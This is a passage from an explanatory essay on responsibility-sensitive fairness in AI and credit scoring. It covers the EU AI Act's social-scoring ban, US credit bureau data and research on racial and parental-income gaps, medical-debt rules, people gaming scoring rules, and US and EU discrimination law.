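The Act's ban on social scoring is narrower than the phrase suggests. An agency may still use AI to assess people for a specific lawful purpose with relevant data. A benefits office that checked wage records against a work requirement would probably be within the law, however harsh the requirement. Systems that assess eligibility for public benefits instead fall under the Act's high-risk rules, which require good data and human oversight, among other things. Most credit scores also fall under these rules, in addition to having their own body of law.

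The ban also applies only to AI systems, and the Act's definition leaves out programs that only follow rules written entirely by people. A check that refuses anyone with more than R624 in deposits may therefore be too simple to count, as may a rule that treats a failure to respond as fraud. The Dutch risk model is more likely to count, since it learned from past cases and used nationality to select people for investigation. But officials assigned the intent label themselves, and the ban wouldn't have covered that decision.

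A rent fund in Europe could ask for Dev's payslips to see whether he can pay the rent. If it bought data on what he spends in bars, used AI to rate how responsible he is and refused him on that basis, it would be using behaviour from one part of his life to penalise him in another, which is close to what the first condition describes. Data from his old employer about missed shifts is harder to classify. The fund could argue that his job loss is related to the rent because it caused the arrears, and a court would have to decide whether that connection is close enough.

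## Credit scores and the behaviour they record

Banks have rated people's conduct for much longer than welfare agencies have, and they can check their forecasts against what borrowers repay. Credit scores also seem to suit responsibility-sensitive fairness better than most measures, because they leave out race, income and address and depend largely on whether people paid their bills. How well they suit it depends on why people miss payments and how people behave once they know they are being scored.

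### From a bill to a loan decision

In the United States, banks, phone companies and debt collectors send records to credit bureaus, private companies that keep a file on most adults. A file lists a person's accounts, their balances and limits, late payments, bankruptcies, recent applications for credit, and unpaid bills that have gone to a debt collector. A late payment stays in the file for seven years.

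Scoring companies use old credit files to learn which records tended to come before trouble repaying. VantageScore 4.0, a common score that runs from 300 to 850, predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any account within two years.

The lender then needs a cutoff score. Suppose a bank earns $150 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $600 on each loan that goes bad. It breaks even when one loan in five goes bad, because four profits of $150 cover one loss of $600. The bank finds the score at which 20% of past borrowers failed to repay, say 640, and refuses anyone below it. If its profit fell to $100 a loan, it would break even at one bad loan in seven, and the cutoff might rise to 670. The bank would then refuse an applicant with a score of 650 whom it would have accepted before, although nothing about her had changed.

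### One record with many causes

A missed payment looks like a choice because someone agreed to pay by a certain date and didn't. But if Ana and Dev each fall 90 days behind on a $120 phone bill, Ana because she was laid off and Dev because he spent the money on drink, the phone company reports the same thing about both.

Illness can damage a credit file both by adding a bill and by stopping the wages that would have paid it. Family matters too. If Ana's former colleague lost her job on the same day but borrowed $500 from her parents, her file would stay clean, with no record of their help. Even homeowners who owe more than their house is worth, and who might gain by walking away, mostly default for other reasons, according to research by Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel.

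### The records of 25 million Americans

Credit files don't record people's backgrounds, so until recently nobody could say how closely credit scores follow them. In *Credit Access in the United States* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues linked the credit files of more than 25 million people to census and tax records. For people born between 1978 and 1985, the linked records also showed where they grew up and what their parents earned.

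| Group | Average score in 2020 | Share who had fallen 90 days behind |
|---|---|---|
| White | 719 | 36% |
| Black | 621 | 73% |
| Hispanic | 670 | 50% |
| Asian | 746 | 20% |
| Parents in the poorest fifth | 630 | 62% |
| Parents in the richest fifth | 740 | 20% |
| White, lower-income family, Brooklyn | 719 | 33% |
| White, lower-income family, Indianapolis | 629 | 64% |

The late-payment figures for race and parental income describe people at age 30 and cover the previous four years. The gaps appear by age 25 and hardly narrow afterwards. The most common source of serious lateness was a phone, television, electricity or gas bill that had gone to a collector, rather than a loan. Medical bills came next.

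Parents can help a child start with a better credit score by adding her to their credit card as an authorised user. This accounts for at most 12% of the score gap between Black and white Americans and 19% of the gap by parental income. Late payments account for another 65% of the racial gap and 66% of the gap by parental income.

The formula doesn't seem to exaggerate these differences. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell seriously behind in the next four years, compared with 47% of white borrowers. The score therefore fails predictive value parity, but by making Black borrowers look safer than they turned out to be. This doesn't rule out discrimination by loan officers, which other studies have found.

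### Where repayment comes from

Income differences explain only a small part of the gap. In their twenties, Black Americans in the study ranked about 16 percentile points below white Americans in income, and each point was associated with a 0.35-point difference in the chance of falling behind. That predicts a gap of about 5.5 points, but the actual gap was 37. Adding wealth raises the explained share to about a third. Even among people who earned more than $300,000 in each of five years, Black people were 37 points more likely than white people to have fallen behind.

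Evidence from families who moved suggests that choice does not explain the rest. Bakker and colleagues compared children whose parents moved between the same kinds of counties at different times. The longer a child lived in a county where people paid their bills, the more likely she was to pay her own as an adult. The timing of a move made no difference if it came before the child's birth or after she was about 25. The result also held when siblings were compared, so it doesn't just reflect which families chose to move.

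Childhood exposure accounts for about 52% of the differences between hometowns. In the table, the gap in late payment between Indianapolis and Brooklyn is 31 points. If the average result applied to those two places, a child who moved from Indianapolis to Brooklyn at birth would close about 16 points of that gap, and one who moved at twelve would close about 8. Higher adult earnings explain only about a tenth of the exposure effect.

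The researchers are less sure what children pick up. Knowledge of interest, inflation and diversification explains little of the gap between Black and white respondents. Allowing for it in one survey reduced the gap from 18.5 points to 17.7. In another survey, people from poorer families and from places with low repayment rates gave money to relatives and friends more often and found it harder to borrow from them, which may explain part of the gap. Bakker and colleagues also suspect that children learn local ways of handling money. People who grew up where car loans often go bad, such as North Texas, are more likely to fall behind on car loans in particular. The researchers call this explanation suggestive.

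If hometown counts as one of Roemer's circumstances, a clean credit file puts a woman from a lower-income white family who grew up in Indianapolis in the best 36% of her type, but one who grew up in Brooklyn only in the best 67%. Roemer would credit the woman from Indianapolis with more effort, while the bank gives both the same score. Like the population estimates of inequality of opportunity, though, the study can't measure how much of one person's unpaid phone bill is due to her childhood and how much to her own choices.

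The evidence suggests that help would do most good early in life. Bakker and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving people $1,000 a month for three years had no significant effect on serious lateness in repaying debt. They favour programmes for children and young adults, much as Roemer would rather help children than compensate adults.

### Medical debt

Medical debt is the clearest case of a record that mostly reflects bad luck, and it is also a weak predictor of repayment. In 2014, Kenneth Brevoort and Michelle Kambara of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that people whose collections were mainly medical repaid about as well as people with credit scores 10 points higher. For people who had paid off their medical collections, the difference was about 20 points.

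VantageScore 4.0 no longer uses medical bills, and since 2023 the three main credit bureaus have left out medical collections that are paid, under $500 or less than a year old. Larger unpaid debts can still appear on credit reports, and some older scores still count them.

In January 2025 the CFPB issued a rule that would have removed the remaining medical debt from credit reports. Axios' *Court nixes leaving medical debt off credit reports* (2025) put this debt at $49 billion, owed by about 15 million people. Under the Trump administration, the agency joined the credit industry in asking a federal court in Texas to strike down its own rule, and the court did so on 11 July 2025. The CFPB now says that the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets bureaus report medical debts in coded form, so the agency had no power to forbid it.

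More than a dozen states have their own bans, but it is unclear whether federal law overrides them. The Texas judge remarked that it does, though the Lown Institute's *CFPB rule to remove medical debt from credit reports blocked in court* points out that he wasn't deciding that question. National Law Review's *Texas Court Vacates CFPB Medical Debt Reporting Rule* reports that a federal appeals court had taken the opposite view in 2022. In October 2025 the CFPB sided with the Texas judge in an interpretive rule, which Goodwin's *CFPB Issues Rule that FCRA Preempts State Measures Barring Medical Debt* (2025) describes as a reversal of the agency's 2022 position. An interpretive rule gives the agency's reading of the law, and courts can disagree with it. Whether a hospital bill counts against Carla may therefore depend on which state she lives in and which court hears the case.

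### Thin files and other records

About 91% of Americans have a credit file by age 30, and the share is similar across races and income groups. Some files are thin, with too few accounts or too short a history to support a good forecast. FICO, VantageScore's main competitor, won't score someone until she has had an account for six months.

Careful borrowers are hard to recognise when their credit files are thin, meaning they contain little history. Research by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson shows that minority borrowers with thin files who repay reliably are grouped with riskier ones, so they get the score of a mediocre group. More data would help these reliable borrowers, but it wouldn't necessarily narrow the gaps between groups. Other research on mortgage applicants found that adding account information would widen the gap between Black and white applicants' scores.

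Rent is an obvious addition, since many people with thin files have paid it for years. In 2021 the mortgage company Fannie Mae began to count a year of on-time rent in an applicant's favour. In a sample of people whom its system had turned down and who hadn't recently owned a home, it found that 17% could have qualified with their rent history. Fannie Mae doesn't count missed rent against anyone. A bureau that also recorded late rent would help tenants who always pay on time, but it would add another negative entry to the files of people in Ana's position.

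Cash-flow data comes from bank accounts and shows wages, spending and how often the balance runs out. FinRegLab, a research organisation, studied several lenders in 2019 and found that such data predicted repayment, including for people with little credit history. It also shows more about causes than a credit file does. A lender could see that Ana's wages stopped in March and her phone bill went unpaid in April. But Ben's account would look the same, because a bank statement doesn't show whether someone resigned or was laid off.

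### What people do when behaviour counts

Lenders that score behaviour give people a reason to change it. Suppose someone owes $900 on a credit card with a $1,000 limit. Scores usually fall when people use most of their limit, so she wants to lower the share she uses from 90%. She could get it to 45% by paying off $450, which would make her a safer borrower, or by asking the bank to double her limit, which would leave her debt unchanged. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) notes that most earlier theory treated all such responses as manipulation, although in credit an action that raises someone's score can also improve the outcome the lender cares about.

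Some lenders in Kenya use applicants' phone activity to decide on small loans, and borrowers have learned to exploit this. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a day. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested how ordinary people respond. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded calls, texts and other activity. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid weekly rewards instead.

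1. In some weeks, participants were paid the same whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones.
2. In others, the app offered money for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how hard each behaviour was to change.
3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use made them look like a certain type of person, for example a high earner. Some participants saw the exact rule, and others didn't.

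Participants who could see the rule mostly changed their behaviour in the direction it rewarded, while those who had to guess often changed theirs in the wrong direction. For standard rules, the typical error in the payments rose 23%, from $3.78 when the rule was secret to $4.64 when it was public.

The researchers had also designed rules that allow for such changes. In their model, a person who would normally do something x₀ times gets β cents each time she does it and finds it harder to change the further she moves from her habits. If c measures that difficulty, she does best by choosing:

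x = x₀ + β/c

The standard rule for identifying high earners paid 0.625 cents for each call made and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. With the estimated values of c, 0.48 for calls and 0.035 for texts, the model predicts about 1.3 extra calls a week but 11 fewer texts. Texts helped predict income only while nobody had a reason to stop sending them. The robust method chooses the weights that predict best after people have adjusted. It left the payment for calls almost unchanged but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, and the model then predicts only three fewer texts a week.

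With the robust rules made public, the typical error was $4.13 (11%) lower than with the standard rules. For the income rule alone, the improvement was not statistically significant. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income. The experiment is better evidence about how people respond to rules than about whether phone use predicts who will repay.

Keeping rules secret is the usual defence against manipulation, but it conflicts with borrowers' interest in knowing how to improve. American lenders must already give applicants the main reasons for a refusal. Another defence is to retrain the model regularly, but in one simulation the rules never stabilised because people kept finding ways around each new one.

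The robust method also conflicts with responsibility-sensitive fairness, because it gives less weight to behaviour that people can easily change and more to behaviour they can't. At the extreme, the most reliable measure would be people's birthplace, which they can't change and aren't responsible for. A designer who wants to reward choices has to use measures that people can influence, and people can usually fake those measures.

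### Who can adapt

In Nairobi, people who said they had advanced technical skills found it about 9% easier than others to change their phone use. The differences between individuals were larger. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th and, according to the formula, would change her behaviour twice as much for the same reward.

A cutoff can turn a difference in the cost of raising a credit score into a refusal. Suppose two people both score 640, the bank lends at 660, and a loan is worth $150 to each of them. Reaching 660 would cost one of them $100 in fees and time, and the other $200. Only the first will raise her score, so the bank will treat her as the safer borrower, although they started out equally safe. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) calls the cost of meeting a criterion a social burden, and argues that any fixed cutoff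 fails to treat similar people similarly. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) reports earlier findings that making a rule harder to manipulate can burden people unequally.

Money and family widen the difference. The woman with the $900 balance needs a spare $450 to improve her position honestly. A teenager whose parents add her to their credit card gets a better credit file without doing anything, and Black and Hispanic children are half as likely as white children to get this help.

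### The lender's reply

A lender can answer most of these complaints by saying that a credit score is a prediction of repayment, not a judgment of the borrower. This is a good answer when the score is used for lending. Ana may be blameless, but if she can't repay, a loan will leave her with more debt and a worse credit record. If society owes her something for her bad luck, a grant would serve her better, and there is no obvious reason for the bank to pay for it.

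If a low credit score isn't a judgment of Ana, nobody else can use it as evidence of her character, though users of scores often overlook this. Each new use needs its own evidence that the score predicts something relevant.

The Federal Trade Commission found in 2007 that scores based on credit records predict car insurance claims, though it couldn't establish why. A careful driver whose credit record suffers after she loses her job can therefore pay more for cover. California and a few other states don't allow insurers to use credit records to set car premiums.

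Tenant screening separates choice from circumstance less well. SafeRent, an American company, scored applicants for landlords partly on their credit history. Tenants in Massachusetts sued because the score did not account for housing vouchers, through which a public agency pays much of the rent. For those tenants, old credit card debts are a poor guide to whether the landlord will be paid. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and agreed to stop scoring applicants who use vouchers.

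Employers have the weakest case for using credit records. They can see a version of an applicant's credit report with her permission, but not her score. In 2010 a TransUnion official told Oregon legislators that the credit bureau had no research linking credit reports to job performance or fraud. A check could also keep Ana out of work because of the damage her layoff did to her file. Evidence on this is mixed. Will Dobbie and colleagues found that removing old bankruptcies from people's reports had almost no effect on their employment. Bans on credit checks can also backfire. Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson found that the bans reduced the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by about three percentage points, apparently because employers relied on interviews and other methods that were even less accurate for Black applicants.

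The rent fund could also buy credit reports, but it would first have to decide whether unpaid bills are a sign of need or of carelessness. Treating them as a sign of need would move Dev up the list, while treating them as a sign of carelessness would move both Dev and Ana down.

### What discrimination law permits

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, the main American law on lending discrimination, forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because their income comes from public assistance. It doesn't mention parental income or hometown. A bank may therefore refuse someone whose low score stems from childhood poverty, as long as it isn't deliberately using her background as a substitute for race.

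For almost 50 years, the regulation under the Act also covered disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more than others without sufficient business justification. The CFPB removed this coverage in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. When the rule came out, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) said it was unclear whether courts would accept the agency's reading of the Act.

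KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, or state laws on disparate impact. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules. In the European Union, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score that lenders rely on heavily. People then have rights against the bureau as well as the bank, including the right to contest the result.

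None of these laws requires a lender to ask why someone missed a payment. American law also stops banks, much as it stops employers, from ranking applicants within racial groups. The Act does allow special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but the 2026 rule added conditions to them. To rank people within parental-income groups instead, a bank would have to find out what their parents earned, which credit files don't record.
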